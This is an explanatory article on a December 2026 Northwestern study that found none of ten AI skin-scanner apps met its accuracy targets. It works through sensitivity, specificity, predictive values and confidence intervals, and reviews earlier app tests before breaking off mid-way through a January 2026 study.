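# The December 2026 study of AI skin-scanner apps, and the evidence on whether such apps detect skin cancer

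## How skin-scanner apps work and how their accuracy is measured

A skin-scanner app is a publicly available smartphone app that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to judge whether a mole or other spot on the skin may be cancer. The user photographs the spot and the app gives a result, often a colour or a risk level, sometimes with advice about seeing a doctor. On 1 December 2026 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a Northwestern University study of ten such apps, none of which met the study's accuracy benchmarks, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026).

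### Skin cancers and the usual route to a diagnosis

Doctors call any mole, spot, patch or growth on the skin a lesion, whether or not it is harmful. Most cancerous lesions are basal cell carcinomas, which may look like a shiny pink bump or a flat patch, or squamous cell carcinomas, which tend to be rough, growing lumps or reddish patches. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) estimates more than 5 million cases of the two a year in the United States, but the true number is unknown because cancer registries do not require reports of them. Surgeons cure nearly all of these cancers by removing the lesion. Melanoma, which starts in the cells that give skin its colour, is far rarer. Invasive melanoma makes up about 1% of skin cancer cases but causes most skin cancer deaths. It is expected to kill 8,510 people in the United States in 2026.

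Early diagnosis matters most for melanoma because it is the most likely of these cancers to spread. *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute's SEER registry programme, puts five-year survival at 100% for melanoma that had not spread by diagnosis, 76% for melanoma that had reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% for melanoma that had reached distant parts of the body. These figures leave out deaths from other causes. Some of the gap probably reflects differences between tumours, since doctors have more time to find slow-growing ones early. Even so, a melanoma that someone wrongly dismisses while it is still curable can spread to the lymph nodes or further.

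Many tests of apps also count precancerous lesions. The usual example is actinic keratosis, which is commonly caused by long sun exposure and is linked to a higher risk of squamous cell carcinoma. The category has no sharp boundary, so a tester's choice of which lesions to include can change an accuracy figure considerably. The British company Skin Analytics makes DERM, software that reads skin images for clinics and is not a consumer app. In one pooled analysis, the company's premalignant category also included atypical naevi (odd-looking moles) and squamous cell carcinoma in situ, which has not yet grown below the skin's outer layer. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) reports that DERM caught more than 90% of the actinic keratoses and in situ carcinomas, but claims only "above 65%" for atypical naevi.

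To diagnose a lesion, a dermatologist examines it, often through a dermoscope (a lit magnifying lens that rests on the skin), and decides whether to take a biopsy. The dermatologist Angela Lamb told ABC News that "we actually need to see it" before making that decision. In a biopsy, the doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist's reading is the closest thing to a definitive diagnosis. Below, "concerning lesion" means one that a biopsy has shown to be precancerous or cancerous.

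Researchers can test an app against biopsy results or against expert opinion. Biopsies give a firm answer, but doctors do not remove every plainly harmless mole, so the only harmless lesions in the sample are those that had worried a doctor. Expert opinion avoids this problem but is less certain. In *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment*, Kränke, Efferl and colleagues (2025) argue that removing every harmless mole for research would be neither ethical nor practical, and they used expert opinion instead. Two of them have worked for the maker of the app they tested, Austria's SkinScreener. Three dermatologists graded 1,428 photographs from the app's users, and all three agreed on 63% of them. The app had rated 71 lesions as low risk when the panel disagreed. The senior dermatologist looked at those 71 again, knowing the app's ratings, and sided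 with the app on 22 of them.

### From photograph to verdict

A scan starts with a photo of the skin. SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026), for a Dutch app, tell the user to find even light and hold the phone 10 to 20 centimetres from the skin. The app takes the photo automatically once it detects a spot that is clear and in focus. Other apps also accept existing photos. Acina's *AI Dermatologist*, for example, lets users take a photo or upload one, according to its store listing. Uploading lets researchers test an app on stored pictures without a patient present.

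SkinVision advises against photographing spots under a nail, on the lips, in a skinfold, near a scar or under a lot of hair. It advises against use on darker skin (types IV to VI on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale), citing camera limitations. It also excludes spots surrounded by open sores, bleeding or scabs, which is awkward because a sore that does not heal is one of the American Cancer Society's warning signs for skin cancer.

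Next, a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, computes a probability for each possible label, such as "melanoma" or "harmless mole", from the photograph. To train the network, developers feed it thousands of labelled images, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings until the outputs come close to the labels. The developers don't write rules about features such as ragged borders. Kränke and colleagues report that SkinScreener's developers used 47 possible labels, trained the network on 18,384 images and held back 1,192 for testing.

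Board-certified dermatologists labelled the photographs used to train SkinVision's network, so it learned to match what doctors see in a picture, which is not always what a pathologist would find in the tissue. Testing can also mislead when a collection includes several pictures of the same lesion. *GAMF-Net* (2026), a paper on classifying lesions from smartphone images, describes a public collection called PAD-UFES-20 that has 2,298 pictures of only 1,641 lesions. A developer who splits such a collection at random can end up testing a network on lesions that were also in its training data, which makes its accuracy look higher than it is.

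To turn a probability into a verdict, an app uses a threshold, the score above which it labels a lesion suspicious. In interviews for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, every group raised the difficulty of setting this threshold, and several participants wanted a middle band in which borderline lesions would get a further check. SkinScreener has three classes: green for benign, yellow for suspicious and red for highly suspicious. Three classes require two thresholds, so anyone measuring the app's accuracy must choose which one separates positive from negative results. Kränke and colleagues counted yellow and red together as "non-benign". If they had counted only red, the same software would have missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms.

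The last step is telling the user the result. SkinVision advises users with a high-risk result to see a doctor, preferably within four weeks. After a low-risk result, it suggests checking the spot again within three months or, if the user has reported itching, bleeding or another symptom, sends a personal follow-up message some days later. Dermatologists also review photographs that the algorithm flags, so the service is partly human. Acina promises a "preliminary visual assessment" and states that its app is not a diagnostic tool, so a tester has to decide whether such an assessment counts as a warning. SkinVision also warns that photos of the same spot taken in quick succession may produce different risk results, and advises seeing a professional when they do.

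### Three kinds of picture

A dermoscopic image is a magnified, specially lit picture taken through a lens held to the skin. A clinical photograph is a picture of the skin taken by clinic staff with an ordinary camera. Users' own photographs are harder to describe because they vary so much. *Beyond Blur* (2026), a paper on picture quality in remote dermatology, lists resolution, lighting, distance, angle and background clutter among the things that differ between smartphone pictures. Researchers have large collections of dermoscopic images; one standard training set, HAM10000, holds 10,015.

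Magnified (dermoscopic) images carry more information than ordinary photographs. By Skin Analytics' own figures, the current version of DERM caught 97.8% of cancers and cleared 77.5% of harmless lesions with dermoscopic images. With ordinary photographs it caught 98.0% of cancers but cleared only 51.1% of harmless lesions, which means nearly half of the harmless lesions raised false alarms. The company tunes its thresholds separately for each kind of image to keep the catch rate high, so the missing information leads to more false alarms rather than more missed cancers.

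Skin-scanner apps are not adjusted for each user's lighting, and their accuracy can fall when people use them at home. In an earlier study in a professional setting, SkinScreener caught 96.4% of suspect lesions and cleared 94.9% of harmless ones. On users' own photographs, Kränke and colleagues found that it caught 76.9% and cleared 80.9%. They suspect that overexposed pictures and scratched skin, among other things, lowered its accuracy. The two studies also differed in their patients and in how they determined which lesions were suspect, so picture quality cannot explain the whole drop. *From ABCD to AI*, a comparison of how reliably several language models that can read images screen for melanoma, describes a similar drop among apps more generally: those with a claimed performance of 95% on stored images often struggle to reach 80% when laypeople use them.

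### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Every lesion in a test is either concerning or harmless, and the app either flags it or clears it, so there are four possible outcomes. The two errors are a false reassurance, where the app clears a concerning lesion, and a false alarm, where it flags a harmless one. The standard accuracy measures are ratios calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

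- Sensitivity = concerning lesions flagged ÷ all concerning lesions
- Specificity = harmless lesions cleared ÷ all harmless lesions
- Prevalence = concerning lesions ÷ all lesions tested
- Positive predictive value = concerning lesions flagged ÷ all lesions flagged
- Negative predictive value = harmless lesions cleared ÷ all lesions cleared

Suppose an app scores 100 lesions from 0 to 1, and biopsy shows that 20 are concerning. Concerning lesions tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap, as they do in practice, because some melanomas look ordinary and some harmless moles look alarming. With the threshold at 0.5, the app flags 14 of the 20 concerning lesions and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. The developer then lowers the threshold to 0.2 and changes nothing else.

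| Threshold | Concerning lesions flagged (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 8 | 70% | 90% | 64% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 28 | 90% | 65% | 39% | 96% |
| Flag everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 20% | none cleared |

At the lower threshold, the app flags four more concerning lesions but also raises twenty more false alarms. With the same network and pictures, lowering the threshold can move a lesion from cleared to flagged but never the reverse, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. To improve both at once, a developer needs a better network or better pictures.

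The bottom row is the reason to distrust either figure on its own. An app that flags every photograph, including one of a freckle, has perfect sensitivity and is worthless. An app that clears everything has 100% specificity, and in this sample it would also be "right" 80% of the time, which is why overall accuracy is a poor guide too. One remedy is the Youden index, which Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, recommend as a minimum check on any diagnostic test:

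J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index is 0 for a test that flags everything, clears everything or decides by coin toss, and 1 for a perfect test. The invented app scores 0.60 at the higher threshold and 0.55 at the lower, although the higher threshold misses six concerning lesions and the lower misses two. Few patients would prefer the higher threshold. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but Silveira and colleagues say that which error is worse is a clinical decision, not a statistical one.

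Real systems behave the same way. *MDSkin-Net* (2026) describes a research network tested on a public image set in which 19.5% of lesions were positive, close to the share in the invented example. At the default threshold of 0.5, its sensitivity was 52.1% and its specificity 94.8%, so it missed nearly half the cancers. Lowering the threshold raised sensitivity to about 70%, with a positive predictive value of around 55%, which implies a specificity of roughly 86%. Skin Analytics instead starts with target sensitivities, 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, then sets thresholds to reach them and accepts the resulting specificity.

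Sensitivity and specificity start from what the lesion is. A person holding a phone has the opposite problem, knowing the verdict and wanting to know the lesion, and predictive values answer that question. They depend on prevalence, as the formulas in *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* make explicit. Writing *se* for sensitivity, *sp* for specificity and *p* for prevalence:

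positive predictive value = (*se* × *p*) ÷ [*se* × *p* + (1 − *sp*) × (1 − *p*)]

negative predictive value = (*sp* × (1 − *p*)) ÷ [*sp* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *se*) × *p*]

If prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the chance that a lesion flagged by the invented app at its lower threshold is really concerning drops from 39% to 5%. The negative predictive value rises to 99.7%, but clearing every lesion without examining it would already give 98%. Prevalence affects very good tests in the same way. Silveira and colleagues give the example of an HIV blood test with 99.7% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity. A positive result is right 95% of the time where 23.1% of people carry the virus, but only about 14% of the time where 0.24% do.

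The textbook rule that sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence holds only if the mix of lesions stays the same, which it often does not in dermatology. In a trial confined to lesions already due for biopsy, a version of DERM had a specificity of 18%. The current version had a specificity of 77.5% in consecutive clinic cases, where a doctor's diagnosis could be used instead of a biopsy and many harmless lesions were presumably easier to recognise. The software also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of case mix alone, but comparing two specificities requires knowing which harmless lesions each study included.

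Sensitivity estimates are also imprecise when a study includes few cancers. In the same biopsy trial, DERM flagged all 11 melanomas, a sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result) ran from 71.5% to 100%.

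## The Northwestern test of ten apps

The Northwestern study is titled *Clinical Performance of Mobile Applications for Detecting Skin Cancer*. Хусаинов (2026), writing for the Russian site Medical Insider in *Ни одно из 10 приложений для проверки родинок не распознало рак кожи*, lists Zhang, Ahmed and Marzouk as the first three authors and the dermatologist Murad Alam as the senior author. The study was cross-sectional. The researchers ran each app on photographs of lesions with known diagnoses and did not follow the patients afterwards. The photographs came from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Northwestern Medicine in Chicago.

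### The apps and the photographs

The researchers found 16 eligible apps in the Apple and Google stores, with names like "AI dermatologist" and "AI skin scanner". Six had disappeared from the stores by April 2026, and the team tested the remaining ten. Khusainov doesn't explain why the six disappeared, so it is unclear whether they were better or worse than the apps tested.

The photographs came from 193 patients of the two hospitals' dermatology departments, according to Europa Press' *Diez aplicaciones de IA para detectar el cáncer de piel, a examen* (2026). Хусаинов reports that 110 of the lesions were harmless and 83 were concerning, including 20 melanomas. The total number of lesions matches the number of patients, so the researchers evidently scored one lesion per patient. The other 63 concerning lesions included basal cell carcinomas, squamous cell carcinomas and precancers, but neither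 account gives the number of each.

ABC News says the apps were compared with doctors' assessments, while Europa Press and Хусаинов specify that every lesion's diagnosis had been confirmed by biopsy. Pathologists made the diagnoses before the researchers used the apps, so the apps' ratings could not influence them, as they might have in the SkinScreener study. But the 110 harmless lesions had all worried a doctor enough to be biopsied, so they were probably harder to recognize as harmless than the ordinary moles most people would scan.

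The Northwestern test used the same set of lesions for all ten apps, so easier patients or a better photographer cannot explain why one app caught far more cancers than another. This makes the results easier to compare than figures that different companies have published from different clinics.

### What an app had to do to pass

The researchers set targets for each app of flagging at least 90% of the concerning lesions (75 of 83) and clearing at least 80% of the harmless ones (88 of 110). The higher target for concerning lesions fits Alam's view that the biggest risk is an app confidently clearing a melanoma.

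An app that barely passed would still have missed 8 concerning lesions and raised 22 false alarms. In this sample, where 43% of the lesions were concerning, its warnings would have been right 77% of the time and its all-clears 92% of the time.

Figures from the previous section give a rough idea of how demanding the targets are. DERM, the clinic software, would have narrowly missed the specificity target with dermoscopic images. SkinScreener, a consumer app, would have met both targets on its results from a professional setting but failed on users' own photographs. The comparison is rough because those studies used other patients and other ways of deciding which lesions were suspect.

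### The results

None of the ten apps reached both targets. Гоменюк (2026) gives the range of scores in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a report for the Russian science site N + 1. The counts below are calculated from those percentages and the number of lesions in each group.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning lesions flagged (of 83) | 35 (42.2%) | 80 (96.4%) | 75 (90%) |
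| Harmless lesions cleared (of 110) | 0 (0%) | 88 (80%) | 88 (80%) |
| Melanomas flagged (of 20) | 0 (0%) | 20 (100%) | none reported |

Each row covers all ten apps, so the lowest and highest scores in different rows may come from different apps. No app both caught 80 concerning lesions and cleared 88 harmless ones.

Хусаинов reports that two apps met the sensitivity target by marking almost any photograph as suspicious. Гоменюк reports that two apps caught every melanoma but had a specificity of no more than 15%; these are probably the same two. If the 15% refers to the 110 harmless lesions, each app cleared at most 16 of them and raised at least 94 false alarms. Even with the highest sensitivity in the study, such an app would have a Youden index of only 0.11, little better than a coin toss. At best, 46% of the lesions it flagged would be concerning, compared with 43% of all lesions in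 the set, so its warning adds very little information.

One app met the specificity target but missed too many cancers. Гоменюк writes that its specificity exceeded 80%, although the same article gives 80% as the top of the range. The app probably cleared exactly 88 of the 110 harmless lesions, which is 80% and enough for a target of "at least" 80%. It must have missed nine or more of the 83 concerning lesions, since otherwise it would have passed the whole test.

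The remaining seven apps met neither target, but they were not necessarily the worst of the ten. An app can meet one target by flagging every lesion, or the other by clearing every lesion. An app that caught 85% of the concerning lesions and cleared 75% of the harmless ones would have missed both targets but been far more useful than one that flagged nearly every photograph. The published ranges do not rule out such an app among the seven, and checking for one would require both scores for each app.

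#### The app that missed every melanoma

One app missed all 20 melanomas, the most dangerous kind of lesion in the test. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist interviewed by ABC News who did not work on the study, called this "incredibly scary". The app must still have caught at least 35 of the 63 precancers and other cancers, or 56%, because every app had a sensitivity of at least 42.2%, which is 35 of the 83 concerning lesions.

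The app is very unlikely to have missed all 20 melanomas by chance. If it had flagged 35 of the 83 concerning lesions at random, the probability of missing every melanoma would have been about two in a million, and lower still if it had flagged more. The network may have learned to treat dark spots as ordinary moles, for example, or the app may have had no working melanoma label. The ranges and press accounts don't show which of these explanations, if either, is correct.

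The same app's overall sensitivity could have been as high as 76% if it caught all 63 of the other concerning lesions. A single sensitivity figure for "skin cancer" can therefore look tolerable even when an app misses every melanoma, so the researchers' separate results for melanoma are important.

#### An app that cleared no harmless lesions

The lowest specificity, 0%, is also odd. At least one app cleared none of the 110 harmless lesions, yet no app caught more than 80 of the 83 concerning ones. The app with 0% specificity therefore missed at least three concerning lesions, so on these figures it did slightly worse than an app that flags every photograph.

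This could be chance. If an app cleared three of the 193 lesions at random, all three would be concerning about 8% of the time. Alternatively, the app may have given no usable verdict on some photographs, and the researchers may have counted those as failures to flag, or as errors regardless of the lesion's group.

### How the scoring rules could change the figures

Europa Press, Гоменюк, Хусаинов and ABC News do not name the ten apps, give separate scores for each or include a reply from any of the makers. Хусаинов includes "AI dermatologist" among examples of a type of app name. Acina's app has the same title, but the match is not evidence that the researchers tested it.

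The accounts also leave out some rules that affect the scores. Гоменюк reports that the researchers used two photographs from each patient, which would make 386 in all, but does not explain how they combined an app's two results for the same lesion. They might have counted a lesion as flagged if either photograph produced a warning, or only if both did.

The choice can matter a great deal. For example, a hypothetical app might flag 80% of photographs of concerning lesions and 20% of photographs of harmless ones, with independent errors on the two photographs.

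| Rule for calling a lesion suspicious | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph only | 80% | 80% |
| Either of two photographs flagged | 96% | 64% |
| Both photographs flagged | 64% | 96% |

With one photograph, or with two that must both produce a warning, this app meets only the specificity target. If a warning from either of two photographs is enough, it meets only the sensitivity target. The real effect of a second photograph would be smaller, because two pictures of the same lesion look alike and an app that misjudges one will often misjudge the other.

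The researchers could also have scored every photograph separately. The percentages fit either method, because 35 of 83 lesions and 70 of 166 photographs are both 42.2%, and 80 of 83 lesions and 160 of 166 photographs are both 96.4%.

Graded verdicts raise a similar problem, because the Northwestern team would have needed a rule for counting any middle category, as SkinScreener's testers did when they counted yellow as a warning. The team would have needed another rule for apps that name a possible condition or advise seeing a doctor without calling the lesion suspicious. If an app gives that advice with nearly every result and testers count it as a warning, its sensitivity will be close to 100% and its specificity close to 0%. Two of the ten apps had roughly that pattern. Their networks may have been poor at telling lesions apart, or cautious wording may have hidden whatever ability they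 had. Either way, a warning on almost every spot doesn't help a user decide which one to show a doctor, but a developer can fix wording much more easily than a network.

The app that missed all 20 melanomas probably performed poorly whichever of these rules was used. If one warning was enough to flag a lesion, the app gave no warning on any melanoma photograph. If two were required, it might have flagged one photograph of some melanomas and cleared the other, but a user who took only the photograph it cleared would still have received an all-clear.

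According to Europa Press, the researchers concluded that people should not rely on the apps for early detection and that the apps need more rigorous evaluation before they spread widely. Хусаинов notes that this conclusion applies to consumer apps, not to the specialised systems doctors use. The Euronews headline, *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (2026), fits the app that missed every melanoma. It fits the two most sensitive apps less well, because their main fault was warning about nearly everything.

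## What the Northwestern study can and cannot show

It is fair to say that most of the apps in the Northwestern study often missed skin cancer in the test photographs. Only two of the ten reached 90% sensitivity, so the other eight each missed at least 9 of the 83 concerning lesions. Applying this finding to people who photograph their own skin takes more assumptions, because some limits of the study make the apps look better and others make them look worse.

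### What the design gets right

*Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the nine eligible accuracy studies found in a search up to April 2019. Their samples ranged from 15 to 199 lesions. Five studies relied on expert opinion for at least some diagnoses, and in five it was unclear whether the person making the final diagnosis already knew the app's result. The Northwestern team had biopsy results for all 193 lesions before running the apps.

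Biopsy matters because a dermatologist and an app can both mistake a melanoma for a harmless lesion. If the dermatologist's opinion is the standard, the app's mistake is counted as a correct result. Freeman and colleagues raise this problem with a later SkinVision study. A dermatologist had judged each of its approximately 6,000 supposedly harmless lesions from a single online image, so some of them may have been melanomas.

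The Northwestern team also tested products that people could get in April 2026. By contrast, of the six named apps in the nine older studies, only SkinVision was still clearly available when the review came out. All ten apps in the Northwestern study judged the same lesions, so readers can compare their scores directly.

### Photographs taken by staff

Clinic staff took the photographs, and Хусаинов lists their good quality among the study's limitations. The apps probably looked more accurate than they would at home. SkinScreener, for example, was much less accurate at home than in a professional setting. The older studies had the same weakness. In seven of the nine, researchers took the pictures themselves, and some made up to ten attempts to get a usable one.

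Testers also overstate an app's accuracy if they leave out the blurred photographs it rejects. Suppose an app rejects 20 of 100 photographs of cancers and flags 72 of the other 80. Its reported sensitivity is 90%, but only 72 of the 100 patients received a warning. In the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, the share of lesions lost this way ranged from under 2% to 45%. The press accounts of the Northwestern study do not mention rejected photographs. An app should reject few clear hospital pictures, but more of those taken at home.

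However, stored photographs can put some apps at a disadvantage. An app may ask whether a spot itches, bleeds or has changed, and a picture from a hospital archive cannot supply the answer. In a Dutch clinic, a revised version of SkinVision flagged 71% of malignant and premalignant lesions and cleared 56% of harmless ones from the photograph alone. With patients' answers added, the figures rose to 80% and 78%. It is not clear from the press accounts whether any of the ten Northwestern apps ask such questions or, if they do, what the testers entered. The hospital photographs probably gave too favourable a result for apps that use only the picture, but the error could go either way for apps that also rely on answers.

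### Lesions that had already worried a doctor

Every harmless lesion in the Northwestern set had been biopsied, so the study probably understates how well the apps assess ordinary moles. Lynch (2026) notes the same problem with a similar set in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*.

Specificity at home would not necessarily be high. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* describes a study of SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions in which the app labelled 27 times as many lesions high risk as dermatologists did. Its specificity was between 60% and 83%. People also photograph things that are not moles. In the Dutch clinic, more than half of the 73 harmless lesions were conditions such as psoriasis, inflamed hair follicles and scars, rather than moles or the usual harmless growths that resemble them. The revised SkinVision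 cleared 79% of harmless lesions in a set limited to pigmented spots, but only 56% in this mixed one. Partly for this reason, Freeman and colleagues expect accuracy to be worse in the general population than in clinics. Specificity for a given user depends on the mix of plain moles, which raise it, and rashes, which lower it, in the photographs they take.

Selection also affects the concerning lesions. A doctor had suspected each of the 83 strongly enough to remove tissue, so a cancer that looked completely harmless was unlikely to be included. Apps that learned from doctors' labels may well miss such cancers too, in which case the study's sensitivities are somewhat too high.

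### How much 20 melanomas can prove

The most alarming result, the app that missed every melanoma, rests on 20 cases. If an app's true sensitivity for melanoma is *s*, and its errors on different melanomas are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is

(1 − *s*)²⁰

The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is the value of *s* that makes this chance 2.5%, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or about 17%. By the same calculation, the lower limit for an app that caught all 20 is about 83%. The intervals for the larger groups of lesions are narrower, but still wide enough to matter.

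| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 melanomas flagged | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 20 of 20 melanomas flagged | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 75 of 83 concerning lesions flagged | 90% | 82% to 96% |
| 80 of 83 concerning lesions flagged | 96% | 90% to 99% |
| 88 of 110 harmless lesions cleared | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Even allowing for the small sample, the app would miss five melanomas in six at the top of the first interval. It was also the worst of ten, so some bad luck probably contributed to its score. A standard correction for picking one result out of ten raises the upper limit to about 26%, which is still very poor. The perfect scores call for more caution, because an app that caught all 20 melanomas could have a true miss rate of one in six, and the two apps with perfect scores also flagged nearly everything else.

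Taking two photographs of each lesion does not help much here, because the 40 pictures show only 20 different melanomas. The intervals also don't account for kinds of melanoma missing from the sample. Some melanomas have little or no pigment and can look like a pink bump. Freeman and colleagues put these at 2% to 8% of all melanomas. If that range holds for the two hospitals, a random sample of 20 would have a 19% to 67% chance of containing none. Even a large study of typical melanomas could provide little evidence about how apps handle those with little or no pigment.

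### Updates and the choice of targets

Гоменюк describes the apps as those available in April 2026, about eight months before publication, and a developer can replace a network overnight. One revision changed SkinVision's results substantially. In the mixed Dutch set, the original version flagged 26% of malignant and premalignant lesions as high risk and cleared 75% of harmless ones, a Youden index of 0.01. The revised version had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 56%, for an index of 0.27. The update improved the app overall but made false alarms on harmless spots more likely. Some of the ten apps may now be better than their scores, but a buyer can't assume so without a new test.

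None of the press accounts explains why the researchers set the pass mark at 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It is reasonable to want an app that may lead someone not to see a doctor to catch nine cancers in ten, but that is a demanding standard. The 2026 meta-analysis *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?* reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 82% for AI tools, which would narrowly fail on sensitivity. It also cites pooled figures of 74.8% and 81.5% for clinicians working without AI, who would miss the sensitivity mark by about 15 percentage points. These averages come from other images and patients, so they are only a rough guide to how hard the Northwestern set was.

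An app could also miss the targets by chance. An app with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% and a true specificity of exactly 80% would have about a 55% chance of correctly flagging at least 75 of the 83 concerning lesions and a 56% chance of correctly clearing at least 88 of the 110 harmless ones. It would do both only about 31% of the time. The finding that no app met both targets is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds against any app that came close. The worst results do not depend on the choice of targets, because an app that misses every melanoma or clears no harmless lesion would fail any sensible ones.

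### From the hospital sample to a thousand moles

In the Northwestern study, 43% of the lesions were concerning. The share is far lower among spots on ordinary people's skin, so a smaller proportion of an app's warnings would be right.

If 10 of 1,000 moles were cancerous, an app that just met both targets would catch nine of the cancers and miss one. It would clear 792 of the 990 harmless moles and raise false alarms on the other 198. Of its 207 warnings, nine would be right, or about 4%. In the hospital sample, the same app's warnings would have been right 77% of the time.

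The table compares that app with two others. The first has the study's highest sensitivity and a specificity of 15%, the highest specificity of either app with a perfect melanoma score. The second has the study's lowest sensitivity and its highest specificity. Each pair of scores may combine results from different apps.

| App | Cancers caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Warnings that are right | All-clears that are right |
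|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 9 | 198 | 4% | 99.9% |
| 96.4% sensitivity, 15% specificity | 9.6 | 842 | 1% | 99.8% |
| 42.2% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 4.2 | 198 | 2% | 99.3% |

The figures in the last column could mislead people if used in advertising, because they don't measure how likely an app is to detect a melanoma in someone who has one. An app that misses more than half of all cancers could truthfully claim that over 99% of its all-clears are right, since 99% of the moles scanned were harmless.

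The assumed rate of one cancer in 100 moles is probably too low for people who scan only a spot that bothers them. The review by Freeman and colleagues includes a study from a Dutch skin cancer day where visitors chose up to two lesions each. Experts judged 9 of the 109 lesions in the analysis, or 8%, to be malignant or premalignant. At that rate, about 29% of warnings from an app that just met both targets would be correct. Freeman and colleagues give an example with 1,000 adults, 3% of whom have melanoma, and an app with 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity. The app would miss four of the 30 melanomas and give more than 200 people a false alarm, so about 11% of its warnings would be correct.

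People who scan every mole face the opposite problem, false alarms. With a specificity of 80%, someone who scans ten harmless moles once should expect two false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 89%. False alarms can worry patients and take up doctors' time. In a Dutch trial of nearly 20,000 people, reported in MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, free access to an app led to more healthcare visits for harmless lesions but not to more skin cancer diagnoses.

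These calculations don't show how many people an app would harm. A false reassurance does harm if it delays a doctor's visit that the user would otherwise have made, and the Northwestern team tested photographs, not users' decisions. An app that misses a melanoma may seriously harm someone who was about to book an appointment, but it does not directly harm someone who would never have seen a doctor.

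### How well the press coverage fits

The word "often" in the headlines covers a wide range of results. The apps missed between 4% and 58% of concerning lesions, so no single rate describes them all. Two apps flagged at least 75 of the 83 concerning lesions, the other eight flagged no more than 74, and the extremes were 35 and 80. The average miss rate across the ten apps must therefore lie between 14% and 48%, which is high enough to worry about. But this average counts each app equally, regardless of how many people use it. If most people use one of the better apps, or one of the worse ones, their experience will differ from the average.

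Euronews describes the result more accurately in its summary line, that none of the ten apps met the accuracy benchmarks, than in its headline. ABC News reports both kinds of error, writing that the apps "can often miss dangerous spots or incorrectly flag harmless ones". The word "can" helps because it doesn't attribute the same fault to every app.

The more misleading phrase is ABC's statement that the researchers compared the apps with "doctors' assessments". Readers could take this to mean that dermatologists looked at the same photographs and did better. The researchers compared the apps with biopsy results, and the press accounts do not report any doctor's score on the photographs. The original doctors' decisions to biopsy cannot be used as that score. They sent all 193 lesions to biopsy, so if each biopsy counts as a warning, they had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% on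 this set, the same as an app that flags everything. Those figures do not measure the doctors' skill, because the researchers drew the sample from lesions that doctors had already chosen to biopsy. In a fair comparison, doctors and software would judge the same cases, and the cases would not be selected by either one's earlier decisions. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a study that compared doctors directly with a different kind of AI, which beat less experienced clinicians but not the experts.

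## Other tests on stored photographs

The Northwestern result is consistent with earlier tests. Researchers have uploaded existing pictures of skin lesions to consumer apps since at least 2013, and most of the apps have missed many cancers, raised many false alarms, or both. Some other AI systems have scored much better, so the apps' failures are weak evidence of what the technology can do.

### Earlier tests of apps

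In 2013 a University of Pittsburgh team uploaded pictures of 60 melanomas and 128 harmless lesions to four apps. Three of the apps analysed the pictures automatically. Live Science's *Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer* reports that the best of these missed 18 of the 60 melanomas and the worst missed 56. The fourth app sent each picture to a doctor, and HealthDay's *Accuracy of Smartphone Apps for Melanoma Risk Is Variable* reports that it caught 98.1% of the melanomas. That figure probably excludes at least six melanomas on which the service gave no verdict, because one miss in 60 would give 98.3%, while one miss in 52 to 54 rounds to 98.1%.

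Most of the 2013 apps measured particular features of a lesion, such as its border, so their scores have little bearing on today's neural networks. In 2022, Veronica Rotemberg, Allan Halpern and colleagues at Memorial Sloan Kettering tested a later generation, using every app they could find. The center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* puts the average accuracy at 59%. According to Rotemberg, the apps' failure to recognise melanoma was a bigger problem than the one she had worried about, which was that they would call everything melanoma. In Practical Dermatology's *Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*, she said that many of the apps also had fairly low specificity and that the study was too small to measure the risk properly.

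### The January 2026 test of four apps

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) tested ChatGPT and three skin-scanner apps on photographs of 51 cancers and 51 harmless lesions. The scanner apps, Rash Detector, Rash ID and Acina's Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne, cost between $5 and $9.99 a week. ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, was free. Shah and Agarwal excluded Acina's other app, AI Dermatologist, because it returned error messages for most of the pictures.

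The pictures came from Stanford University's Diverse Dermatology Images, a public collection of 656 unmagnified photographs from 570 patients. Pathologists had diagnosed every lesion, and doctors had recorded each patient's skin type in person. Shah and Agarwal drew equal numbers of pictures from three groups on the Fitzpatrick scale: types I–II (the lightest), III–IV and V–VI (the darkest). Shah uploaded each picture to each app three times without knowing the diagnosis.

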